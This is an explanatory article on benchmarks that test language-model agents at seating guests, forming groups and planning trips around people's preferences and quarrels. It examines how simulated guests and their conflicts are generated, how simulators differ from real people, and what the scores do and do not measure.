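# How benchmarks test whether language-model agents respect relationships, preferences and conflicts when arranging people

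## What these tests ask an agent to do

In some benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, a language model must arrange people by seating guests, forming teams, pairing partners or planning a group trip. The model must consider who wants to be with whom and who is on bad terms. Researchers usually present these tests as measures of social intelligence, roughly the ability to understand other people and act wisely among them.

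An agent might be asked to seat six dinner guests at a round table. Ruth and her grown son Daniel have quarrelled. Priya and Tom work in the same office and are in dispute over a promotion. Omar, an old school friend of Daniel's, would like to sit beside him. Lena knows none of the others and hopes to sit beside someone who gardens, which Priya does. The guest list includes none of this, so the agent has to talk to the guests to learn it, decide how much each wish matters, and assign the seats. Someone then has to judge the plan. The sections below cover the parts of such a test in order, from inventing the guests to scoring the result, and then turn to cases that are difficult for this kind of test, such as guests who never state their wishes or wishes that no plan can satisfy together.

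In these tests, a *language-model agent* does the organising. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. It describes a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness" of ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. The people it organises are usually *simulated*, meaning that a second language model writes their lines from a profile the agent cannot see. Papers call these characters NPCs (non-player characters, a term from video games) or user simulators.

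Here, a *social preference* is a person's wish about whom to be placed with, such as Omar's wish to be with Daniel. Economists use the same term for caring about other people's payoffs as well as one's own. One way they study this is the Dictator Game, in which one player divides money with an anonymous recipient who has no say. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play this game. It gave away 46.4% of the money on average, and 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish. But a model that splits money evenly may still fail to seat Omar with Daniel.

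An *arrangement* is an assignment of people to seats, tables, teams, partners or shared plans. An *interpersonal conflict* is a recorded quarrel or tension between two people, which an arrangement should respect, usually by keeping them apart.

Some arrangements come out well by luck. Six people can sit round a table in 120 different orders, if rotating the whole circle counts as no change. A random order keeps Ruth away from Daniel 60% of the time and keeps both quarrelling pairs apart 40% of the time. Omar and Lena each have a 40% chance of getting the neighbour they want. Only 12 orders, or 10%, meet all four conditions. The score that a random arrangement would get is the *chance baseline*, and it depends heavily on the marking rule. Random plans average 50% if each condition earns equal credit, but 10% if only a perfect plan earns credit. A score of 60% is therefore slightly better than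 chance under the first rule and far better under the second.

### From short stories to a simulated room

The early tests were reading exercises. Many adapted the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology, in which Sally leaves a marble in her basket, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Others, such as SocialIQA (2019), used commonsense questions about everyday events and the intentions and reactions of the people in them.

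Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the seating benchmark S³IT, object that fixed stories let models succeed through "heuristic shortcuts" and spurious correlations. A *surface cue* is a word or pattern in the test material that gives away the right answer without the intended reasoning. If the correct container in every marble story were the first one named, a model could score full marks by always choosing that container. *SocialVeil* (2026) adds that fixed questions, however carefully written, leave out the variety of live interaction.

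*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), developed by a group at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, used a conversation instead of a story. Pairs of agents played characters with private goals for up to 20 turns. In one example, two friends are camping on a cold night. One wants to keep the only blanket, and the other wants to persuade the friend to share it. The friend who asks ends up without the blanket, and the two seem to be on worse terms than before. The researchers drew 450 tasks from 90 such scenarios and 40 characters. The characters in a task could be family, friends, romantic partners, acquaintances or strangers, and their relationship determined how much of each other's profiles they could see. Friends saw everything except the secrets, while strangers saw nothing.

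GPT-4 then graded the players on seven scales. A language model used for grading is called an *LLM judge*. The relationship scale runs from −5 to 5, with negative scores if the exchange damaged the relationship, positive scores if it helped, and zero if nothing changed. When models played the characters, GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for reaching the goal, 0.56 for relationships and only 0.22 for keeping secrets. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) still reports all seven scales. In SOTOPIA, a relationship is partly something a conversation can improve or damage, whereas in a seating test it is mostly fixed in advance, and the marker checks whether the plan fits it.

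An agent can agree to come to a party and then not come, and a judge who reads only the conversation will never know. *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a benchmark that scores actions, called Social Tasks in Sandbox Simulation (STSS). One agent in a simulated town receives a task, such as holding a Valentine's Day party, that the 10 to 12 other characters know nothing about. A program tracks everyone's movements and awards marks for who did what, when and where. There are 30 task templates of five types: public events, appointments, finding companions for an outing, online activities and asking for help.

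The best agent, GPT-4 with an added planning module, conveyed or settled everything necessary in 81% of sampled conversations. In the full simulation it averaged 0.55 out of 1. In one run, a character named Wolfgang got several others to agree to exercise in the park at six the next morning, but most of them were still asleep at seven. The simulated guests were at least as responsible for that failure as the organiser. The two figures are also on different scales, so the drop from 81% to 0.55 only roughly measures the gap between what agents arrange in conversation and what then happens. Wang and colleagues ran each simulation only once, because a full evaluation of one agent cost about $300. The planning module raised GPT-3.5 from 0.324 to 0.431, above the 0.399 that GPT-4 scored without it. Scores on this benchmark and later ones therefore measure a model together with its harness, and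 a ranking of agents may not match a ranking of the underlying models.

STSS explicitly leaves feelings out of its scoring. A party would count as a full success if the expected number of guests arrived on time, even if two of them strongly disliked each other. S³IT (December 2025) makes guests' feelings about each other part of the task. Its agent questions a group of simulated people from an invented town, explores a three-dimensional room to find the tables and chairs, and then proposes a seating plan and revises it. The plan has to account for guests' preferences about where they sit, such as a view of the television, and whom they sit with, as well as conflicts between them. *TongSIM* (2025), which describes a general platform for simulated environments, includes the same seating task among its advanced exercises.

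Sun and colleagues distinguish social reasoning from theory of mind, the ability to attribute unobservable beliefs and intentions to others, which the marble stories were designed to test. Their agent has to reason about explicit social information, such as people's stated preferences and relationships it can learn about, and reconcile this with the physical room. This is a narrower ability than the phrase "social intelligence" suggests.

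Simulations have since moved towards people whose attitudes shift as the agent talks to them. *From Vision to Interaction* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a clothing shop as the seller, or in a leaderless group discussion. The agent's task is to persuade people rather than arrange them, but the marking scheme is still useful because it scores separately whether the agent perceived a gesture or a position, inferred the other person's state, changed that person's attitude and reached the goal. Across 12 models, these four scores differed considerably from one another.

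### Three abilities in one score

A good seating plan for Ruth's dinner can draw on three abilities. The first is social knowledge, a grasp of what relationships generally imply. For example, a mother and son who have just quarrelled may be uncomfortable side by side, and a stranger may want to sit beside someone easy to talk to. The second is *elicitation*, which means asking these particular people what they want. Suppose Ruth hopes to make peace with Daniel and wants to sit next to him. An agent that relies on general knowledge will wrongly separate them, but it could avoid this mistake by asking her. The third is computation, which needs no social knowledge. Once the wishes are written down, a short program can try all 120 orders and pick the best.

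Seating plans become harder to compute as parties grow. Sun and colleagues chose seating partly because the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Thirteen people can fill thirteen chairs in about 6.2 billion ways, so an agent might understand all thirteen guests perfectly and still produce a poor plan. If the guests state their wishes plainly, an agent with almost no social knowledge can write them down, search well and produce the best plan.

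Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, offer good evidence that conversing pleasantly is different from finding out what people need. Their benchmark, HICO-Bench, has 180 everyday scenarios, each in two versions that differ in one private fact. For example, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. In one version she can attend and wants him to look over a slide, and in the other she can't and needs him to present. The public information is the same in both, and no plan is right for both, so if Leo just offers to take over, he fails one of them. After the conversation, both players independently write down what they think they agreed. A program checks that the two records match and meet both players' private conditions, and an LLM judge checks that the conversation supports the plan.

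Of the thirteen models tested, twelve averaged above 9 out of 10 on SOTOPIA's scale for reaching the goal, which suggests that the scale no longer separates current models well. Yet 36% of the conversations that scored 8 or more ended in a plan that failed the checks. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash had nearly the same goal ratings, 9.61 and 9.54, but 52% of Luna's plans passed the checks, compared with 82.5% of Gemini's. Every model was paired with the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Because both records have to match, Qwen3-8B may have caused some of the failures, but it cannot explain the 30-point gap between Luna and Gemini.

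A model can also understand a social situation but act poorly in it. In *SocialArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid trained annotators to compare how 15 models continued a scene in character, and to criticise both each model's written reasoning about the people involved and the behaviour it then chose for the character. Six of the ten most common themes in the criticism concerned the choice of behaviour. The researchers conclude that models are limited by how they act rather than by what they understand. The count may partly reflect what annotators find easiest to comment on, but it is still a reason not to infer a model's social knowledge from its finished plan, or the quality of its plan from its social knowledge.

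*Construct validity* is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 61.2% defined their target as a composite of several abilities. The paper recommends measuring those abilities separately, and testing any incidental skill on its own so that a model that lacks the skill isn't mistaken for one that lacks the ability being tested. For Ruth's dinner, that would mean checking whether the agent had recorded her wish correctly before scoring where it seated her.

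Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *NICE* that open-ended scenarios involve so many abilities at once that nobody can trace a failure to its source. Each of the 137 items in their own test targets a single facet of social ability and asks the model to rank three ready-made responses from best to worst. This design makes errors much easier to interpret, but the model doesn't have to question guests or work out a seating plan.

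Researchers can measure parts of an agent's work while keeping the whole task intact. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of planning trips for groups, keeps one table of each traveller's true preferences, hidden from the agent, and another of what the agent has inferred. Comparing them shows how well the agent found out what people wanted, separately from how good its itinerary is. Another method is the *oracle test*, in which researchers rerun the task after giving the agent one part of the solution, to see whether that part was holding it back. Sun and colleagues gave three models a correct description of the room. The models' scores rose sharply, and their scores for company and conflict also rose, although nothing about the guests had changed.

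## How the simulated people, their relationships and their quarrels are made

S³IT draws all its dinner guests from one invented town. Sun and colleagues gave each of the town's 59 residents a name, a 3D body, an age, a gender, a job, a workplace, a home, an income, interests and a dominant hand. The residents form 11 families of up to four generations. Some are couples with one or more children, and others are single parents or stepfamilies. A few families include "left-behind" children, a term used in China for children whose parents have moved away for work. Relatives can be spouses, parents, siblings, grandparents or in-laws. Outside the family, residents know each other as neighbours, friends, colleagues or classmates, as boss and subordinate, or as teacher and student.

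This basic information stays the same across problems, but according to *TongSIM*, each problem gives its guests new hobbies, seating preferences and conflicts.

The dinners take place in five types of room. A program varies each type by moving the furniture and choosing from eight tables and six kinds of chair. S³IT counts a conflict as avoided if the two people are not immediate neighbours, so they may still share a table or face each other across it. The last two columns below assume that guests fill every chair and everyone has two neighbours.

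| Room | Chairs | Pairs who are not neighbours | Chance that a random plan keeps a given pair apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rectangular table | 4 | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| One irregular table | 5 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| One round table | 6 | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Two tables in one room | 10 | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Three tables in several rooms | 13 | 65 of 78 | 83% |

Although a perfect plan is harder to find in a larger room, any single quarrel is easier to avoid by luck.

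Guests can have up to 11 kinds of wish about their seat. A guest may want to see the television, or to sit near the kitchen or far from it. Some care about the temperature, which depends on where the air conditioner is, or about having chopsticks rather than cutlery. Another 18 kinds of wish concern company and fall into three categories. A guest may want to sit with people who have a certain relationship to them, such as family or classmates. Others want a certain type of person, such as "peers" or a "highly-educated group", or someone to discuss a topic with, such as the challenges of research. There are also 12 kinds of conflict, including family conflicts between parents and children, and work issues between colleagues.

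Each guest usually has one to five preferences and up to two conflicts, so a full room of 13 could have as many as 65 preferences. Each preference and conflict has a strength on a three-point scale. The full dataset has 7,000 problems at 70 levels of difficulty. Sun and colleagues say they limited the problems' complexity because of the limits of current agents.

### From a random seating to a list of wishes

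S³IT's program builds each seating problem from its solution. It first seats the guests at random, then gives them preferences and conflicts that this seating satisfies. The agent never sees the original seating.

For example, suppose four guests from Ruth's dinner sit at a table with one chair on each side, numbered 1 to 4 in order round the table. Only chair 1 faces the television, and only chair 2 has chopsticks. Suppose also that Tom and Daniel were once classmates. The program shuffles the guests into the seating below.

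| Guest | Chair | A fact about this seating | A wish the program could derive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | Her chair faces the television | To watch television |
| Priya | 2 | Her place has chopsticks | To eat with chopsticks |
| Daniel | 3 | Priya, who gardens, is beside him | To talk about gardening |
| Tom | 4 | Daniel is beside him | To sit with a classmate |

Ruth sits opposite her son Daniel, and Priya sits opposite her colleague Tom. Because neither pair sits side by side, the program can add a family quarrel between Ruth and Daniel and a work dispute between Priya and Tom. The problem now has four wishes and two quarrels, and the original seating meets every wish and keeps both quarrelling pairs from sitting side by side.

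Four people can take four chairs in 24 ways, and 8 of these put Ruth opposite Daniel. In all 8, Priya is also opposite Tom, and Daniel sits between Priya and Tom. An agent that handles the family quarrel correctly therefore also handles the work dispute and both wishes about company. The other 16 plans meet only one of these four social conditions. Ruth's wish for the television narrows the 8 plans to 2, and the condition about Priya's chopsticks leaves only the original seating. At a table this small, the social conditions overlap so much that a list of six conditions can test little more than one social decision.

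If the shuffle had put Ruth next to Daniel, the program could not have given them a quarrel, because the original seating would then have broken the rule that they sit apart. It could instead have given Ruth a wish to sit with her family. The same mother and son might therefore need to be apart in one problem and want to be together in the next, depending only on where the shuffle put them.

Sun and colleagues chose this method because it guarantees that every problem has a solution, which they consider crucial for a sound evaluation. A low score therefore can't be the result of guests whose requirements were impossible to meet. A program can also produce many problems at a chosen difficulty by changing the room, the preferences and the conflicts.

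Researchers could get the first of these benefits another way for dinners of this size. A solver, a program that searches for the best plan, could find the highest possible score for almost any set of 13 guests, and researchers could mark an agent against that score. This would take more computing, but it would allow dinners where the guests' wishes clash and somebody has to be disappointed.

### Dinners where nobody has to lose

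In S³IT, it is always possible to satisfy every guest. Two guests never both need the only chair that faces the television, and no guest has a wish that only someone they have quarrelled with could meet. The earlier example of Ruth hoping to make peace by sitting next to Daniel could not arise, because the original seating can't place two people both together and apart. Keeping quarrelling guests apart is therefore always right in S³IT.

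The guarantee that a perfect plan exists also makes the strength of a wish less important. Hosts usually need to know how much people care because they can't please everyone, but here a perfect plan satisfies every wish, so strength matters only if the agent fails to find one. By contrast, 77.4% of the tasks in *GroupTravelBench* contain at least one clash between the travellers' preferences.

If every problem in a test has a solution, the test also can't show whether an agent would notice an unsolvable one. One more quarrel, between Daniel and Priya, would make the four-guest problem unsolvable, because only one person can sit opposite Daniel. A good agent would say so rather than present a plan and claim that it suits everybody.

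*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tests this ability on everyday planning problems in Bangla, such as work rosters, journeys and the allocation of hospital beds. Of its 1,000 problems, 256 have no solution. Annotators made these by changing one quantity, time limit or rule in a solvable problem until no plan worked. In one example, a student needs 10 minutes to print her exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00, and then 25 minutes to reach the exam. The earliest she can arrive is 8:35, so the problem becomes unsolvable when the gate's closing time is moved from 8:45 to 8:30.

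GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 99.6% of the impossible problems and GPT-6 Luna 92.2%, while Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, offered a plan for 92.6% of the impossible problems. Some models also called solvable problems impossible. With its extended reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-27B did this for 41.0% of the solvable problems and recognised 64.1% of the impossible ones. With reasoning on, it rejected only 2.0% of the solvable problems and recognised 90.2% of the impossible ones. A test needs both kinds of problem because a model that always answered "impossible" would recognise every impossible case. Always giving that answer would score 25.6% on BANGLAPLAN, and seven of the eleven model set-ups scored lower.

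Older models did much worse on a different test. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested models from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 on 50 planning tasks, ten of them unsolvable. The models recognised the unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. The two tests differ too much to measure progress exactly, but BANGLAPLAN shows that the best current models can usually tell when explicit rules make every plan impossible. They may be less reliable when they first have to learn the rules by talking to guests. S³IT can't measure this because all its problems have solutions.

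### Can a hidden solution make the puzzle easier?

Computer scientists have long used the same method to write logic puzzles, and have found that it can affect how hard the puzzles are. In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore studied puzzles made of many true-or-false variables and a list of rules. Each rule names three variables and a value for each, and at least one of the three must have its named value. The usual way to guarantee a solution is to choose one at random and throw away every rule it breaks.

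The remaining rules tend to favour answers close to the hidden solution. If an answer agrees with the hidden solution on a fraction α of the variables, its chance of satisfying a random rule is 1 − (1 − α³)/7. That is 87.5% for an answer that agrees on half the variables, 91.7% for one that agrees on three quarters, and 100% for the hidden solution. A program that keeps making small changes to satisfy more rules is therefore likely to move towards the hidden solution. Achlioptas and colleagues found that such puzzles were much easier than random ones of the same size. They removed most of this advantage by hiding two exactly opposite solutions, whose effects on the rules largely cancelled out. A seating plan has no obvious opposite, so this remedy would be hard to apply to S³IT.

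A hidden solution doesn't always make a puzzle easier, though. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, studied graph colouring, which is equivalent to seating guests so that no two who have quarrelled share a table. To hide a solution, they assigned guests to tables at random, then added quarrels only between guests at different tables. With five tables, the hidden solution didn't help the solvers they tried until the average guest had about 16 quarrels, above which a standard method could find it quickly. With three tables, the puzzle was easy however many quarrels there were.

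Neither result gives a figure for S³IT. Both concern very large puzzles, with 100,000 "guests" in some of Krzakala and Zdeborová's calculations, while S³IT has at most 13. Its guests also have wishes about chairs and company, and two people who have quarrelled may share a table. But the results are a reason not to assume that more guests and wishes always make a problem harder. In the example with Ruth, each extra wish about a chair left fewer perfect plans but also fixed where one person should sit. Researchers could check the difficulty levels by counting the perfect plans for each problem and measuring how often simple search methods find one.

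### Wishes without a past

The shuffle sets the guests' preferences in each problem, and no shared history explains those preferences. Ruth and Daniel's quarrel, for example, has no starting event and doesn't worsen or heal over time. It may be gone at the next dinner without a reconciliation. This is useful for testing because a model can't do well by remembering what a resident wanted in an earlier problem. However, it also prevents the test from rewarding an agent for noticing how two people's relationship has changed.

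It may also limit how much general social knowledge helps. A human host might guess that an elderly guest prefers a warm seat, or that a new colleague wants to sit with someone friendly. Such guesses work because people's wishes are related to their circumstances. If the program ignores a guest's age and character when it chooses among the facts about a seat, these guesses will be right only by chance.

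*GroupTravelBench* keeps some of these connections when it creates its travellers. Each traveller's profile comes from one of 3,718 anonymised real users, and a traveller cast as a grandfather gets a profile with a suitable age and family situation. A language model then writes the traveller's preferences, which overlap more with the rest of the group's when the relationships are closer. Close companions share broad tastes but differ on particular places, others share only general limits such as a budget, and some have no preferences copied from the group. The people are still invented, but an agent that knows what one family member likes has some basis for guessing what another will like.

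### Quarrels only between people who know each other

Relationships do affect one part of S³IT: the kinds of conflict two guests can have. Sun and colleagues assume that strangers have none. They added conflicts to make the task more realistic, and a disagreement between colleagues is more believable if it is about work than about an inheritance.

The assumption also gives the agent information before it asks any questions. If two guests are colleagues, any quarrel between them is probably about work. If the agent knows that Ruth and Priya are strangers, it can be sure that they don't need to be kept apart. This could rule out many pairs. The town's 59 residents make 1,711 possible pairs, and if the 11 families were about equal in size, only about 130 of those pairs would be in the same family. The rest could quarrel only if they knew each other in some other way, for example as neighbours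 or classmates.

Real strangers sometimes need to be kept apart. One may smoke while the other has asthma, or they may be known for opposing political views. A guest may resent someone she has never met, such as her former husband's new wife. An agent that had learned from S³IT to ignore strangers would miss all of these conflicts.

An agent still can't tell from the relationship whether two particular people have quarrelled. If it always separated relatives and colleagues, it would have avoided both quarrels in the first seating of Ruth's dinner without speaking to anyone, but it would have failed after the second shuffle. Tests that change only the relationship label can show how much a model relies on that kind of rule.

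## Finding out what people want by talking to simulated people

The agent in S³IT can't tell from two guests' relationship alone whether they have quarrelled, so it has to question the guests in ordinary language. It condenses each conversation into a profile, in which every entry has a short description and a strength rating of strong, medium or low. If Ruth mentions that she and Daniel aren't speaking, and that it would be nice to see the television, a good profile would rate the quarrel as strong and her wish to see the television as low.

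The agent plans the seating from these profiles, so mistakes in them carry over into the plan. If it leaves out Ruth and Daniel's quarrel, they will sit apart only by luck. Sun and colleagues conclude that current models are good at extracting information from text, but they report scores only for the finished seating plans, not for the profiles. Their oracle test gave the models a correct description of the room but no help with the guests. The models still failed to meet many of the guests' wishes about company, and the test can't show whether poor profiles or poor planning was the reason. A second oracle test that supplied correct profiles would separate the two causes.

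S³IT's guests cooperate when the agent questions them, so it mainly has to cover every topic and record the answers correctly. Sun and colleagues suggest adding uncooperative guests in future. A real Ruth might avoid discussing a family row by telling the organiser that everything is fine, while Daniel talks about it freely. The agent would then have to notice that the two accounts differ and decide which to believe.

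### Travellers who wait to be asked

*GroupTravelBench* (May 2026) makes this stage harder and scores it directly. In each of its 650 tasks, an agent joins a group chat with two to six people who are planning a trip within China. A language model plays each traveller from a table of preferences, which have four levels:

| Level | Example | Points if the plan includes it | Points if the plan leaves it out |
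|---|---|---|---|
| Must | Seeing the Forbidden City | +2 | 0 |
| Prefer | Museums | +1 | 0 |
| Avoid | Fast food | −1 | 0 |
| Reject | Hotpot | −2 | 0 |

For sights and food, preferences at the two strong levels are usually about a particular place or dish, while those at the two weak levels are about a general type. Each traveller also has a maximum budget and a limit on how much to do in a day. The average traveller has about 23 preferences in all.

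The simulated travellers are not allowed to name these levels, so the agent has to infer them from tone. Someone who rejects hotpot refuses it flatly, while someone who wants to avoid it says they would rather not. The instructions make this easier because they list the phrases the simulator should use for each level and give the agent a very similar list for interpreting them. An agent can therefore often judge how much a traveller cares by matching words to the list, without needing much social perception.

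*GroupTravelBench* copies some preferences between close companions, so a husband may have exactly the same budget, means of transport, daily pace and class of hotel as his wife. It justifies this by arguing that close companions rarely disagree about such basics, because otherwise they wouldn't travel together, though plenty of real couples argue about money. The copying also means that an agent could ask the wife about her budget, enter the same figure for her husband, and be right without asking him.

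Besides the tables of true and inferred preferences, the benchmark keeps a third table for each traveller, which starts as a copy of the true one and changes when the traveller agrees to a compromise. If a man who insists on the train agrees to fly, for example, his simulator writes a message accepting the flight in ordinary words and adds a code that updates the third table. The program removes the code before the agent sees the message, so the agent must infer the change from the words alone. The benchmark then scores the agent's table of inferred preferences against the third table.

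The simulated travellers also can't volunteer further wishes after their opening messages, which each reveal one to three preferences. They then speak only if the agent addresses them, someone proposes something they strongly object to, or they want to ask the agent a factual question. This is meant to measure how well the agent asks questions, without help from talkative travellers. The agent is told in its instructions that people won't tell it what it doesn't ask, and is advised to ask specific questions on one to three topics at a time.

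Despite this warning, every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed most of the travellers' preferences. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recorded 64% of them correctly, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Max 31% each, and the other six models between 18% and 30%. The opening messages reveal roughly 4% to 13% of an average traveller's preferences, so the weakest models learned little beyond what was in those messages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 76% for pairs to 57% for groups of six.

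The agents missed preferences even though they had time to ask more questions. The tasks allowed 15 to 25 rounds of conversation, but Qwen3.6-Max used 2.2 on average before producing a plan. GPT-5.1 used more rounds than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (8.9 against 7.3) but learned half as much. An LLM judge still rated the quality of their interaction almost equally. An agent may get a good rating for well-phrased questions even if it leaves out many topics. An agent that misses preferences also misses disagreements between travellers, which may be one reason no model averaged above 55% on the benchmark's measure of fairness.

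These figures measure recall, the share of true preferences that the agent recorded. Recall doesn't fall when an agent also records preferences that nobody has. GPT-5.1 ran without extended reasoning, unlike most of the other models. Newer models may do better than any of these nine.

The choice of simulator could also affect the results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash played all the travellers, so the best agent was talking to a model from its own family. *GroupTravelBench* doesn't show that this helped, and a lead of 33 points is large, but such effects can be hard to detect. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users gave one chosen agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of four sets of checks for simulators detected it. Recall in *GroupTravelBench* doesn't depend on the travellers'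 feedback, so this bias couldn't affect it directly. A rerun with another company's model playing the travellers would show whether the lead holds.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The simulated travellers in *GroupTravelBench* are unusually reticent, since they never volunteer a wish, but in other ways they are ideal informants. They must state their preferences accurately and give the exact names of places. They don't forget what they wanted, and they change their minds only when the agent asks them to compromise. The largest studies of how closely such characters resemble real people concern customer service.

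*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 user simulators on τ-bench, a popular test in which an agent helps customers of an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, the people, mostly English speakers in the United States, played the same customers in the same 165 tasks as the simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

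An index from 0 to 100 summarises the comparison by averaging six scores. Four describe how customers behave: their style, how much information they give at a time, how they ask for or offer clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers, and the sixth compares the ratings they give it afterwards. The score for each behavioural measure is twice the smaller of the simulated and real figures, divided by their sum. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, so the score is 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100.

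The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7. Simulated customers tended to write long, polite messages and give all their details at once. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Real customers were more likely to complain or make accusations, while simulated ones more often just tried another approach. In what Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode", the agent succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 63.6% with real ones.

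More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, and attempts to make simulators more realistic had mixed results. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits moved closer to theirs, but its index on a sample of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other researchers had trained to simulate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

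Agents did succeed less often with these four specialised models, but it isn't clear why. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that the models were poor at following the instructions for their roles. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which assistants appeared to perform worse with simulators trained on real conversations, and interprets this as exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. An agent can fail because a simulated customer is realistically vague or because the simulator didn't ask for what it was supposed to, and the success rate alone doesn't show which happened.

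Simulated customers also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale, and its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55%. The same bias could affect any test that asks simulated people whether they are happy with a plan. S³IT avoids this problem because a program checks the seats and the guests never give an opinion on the plan.

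### Whose behaviour the simulator imitates

An average over many customers can hide differences between groups of people. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers first ran all the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o playing both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks that failed in all five runs to tasks that succeeded in all five.

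The researchers chose tasks so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. These averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. When the researchers grouped tasks by their success rate in simulation, the results with people differed from those in simulation by 15.1 percentage points on average. The agent succeeded with people in 30.8% of the tasks that had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0% of those that had succeeded 60% of the time.

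Some of the first gap may come from how the tasks were chosen. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just hard. Chance is a weaker explanation for the second gap. Either way, real people don't always make a task harder for the agent, and researchers can't correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

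Among the American participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were also less accurate for the Black speakers, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the white speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for both Indians and African American Vernacular English speakers. Differences between countries in the agent's success rate were not statistically significant.

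The same caution applies to tests about arranging people. If one model plays every dinner guest, the guests may differ in age, job and family but still talk in much the same way. An agent could then score well even if it misunderstands some real speakers, and the test would not show whose wishes it tends to miss.

Seshadri and colleagues also varied the model that played the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. A nine-point difference between two agents could therefore disappear if researchers tested each with a different simulator. Using one simulator for every agent removes that problem, although another simulator might rank the agents differently.

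Finally, the researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with real ones. The real customers were usually at fault, often because they misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. An organiser has to handle such mistakes too. If Omar says he wants to sit with "Dan" and there are two Dans at the party, a good agent checks which one he means, but a simulated guest who always gives full names would never test this.

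### Simulated quarrels

Customer-service tasks contain irritation but seldom a real quarrel. Two studies by a group at the University of Southern California come closer to one, both using 248 conversations from a collection of role-played disputes. In the role-play, a buyer has ordered a basketball shirt for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The two have already insulted each other in public reviews, and they now argue over a refund, the reviews and apologies. Each can accept an offer or walk away.

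The first study, *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), had pairs of agents act out 250 such disputes for each of four language models. It gave each character a personality described by 15 adjectives and matched the overall mix of personalities to that of the human participants.

| Who played both sides | Average number of rounds | Disputes that ended in a walk-away |
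|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% |

Researchers often claim that simulated customers are too compliant. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) objects that the simulated user in τ-bench can't decline its assigned goal, so its willingness is "a fixed input, not a behavior". In the disputes, where walking away was allowed, Claude never did it, but Gemini did it four times as often as people.

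The models' messages were also angrier than people's. An automatic classifier rated the anger in each message, and the average over a conversation was about 0.29 for people, 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for Claude. This seems to contradict the finding that simulated customers lack frustration, but the difference probably comes from the instructions. A model told to return a parcel does so politely, while one told about an outrageous insult writes angrily. In both cases the models varied less than people did. If this is right, a simulated guest with a quarrel in its profile may reveal it more plainly and consistently than a real guest would, making it easier for an agent to find.

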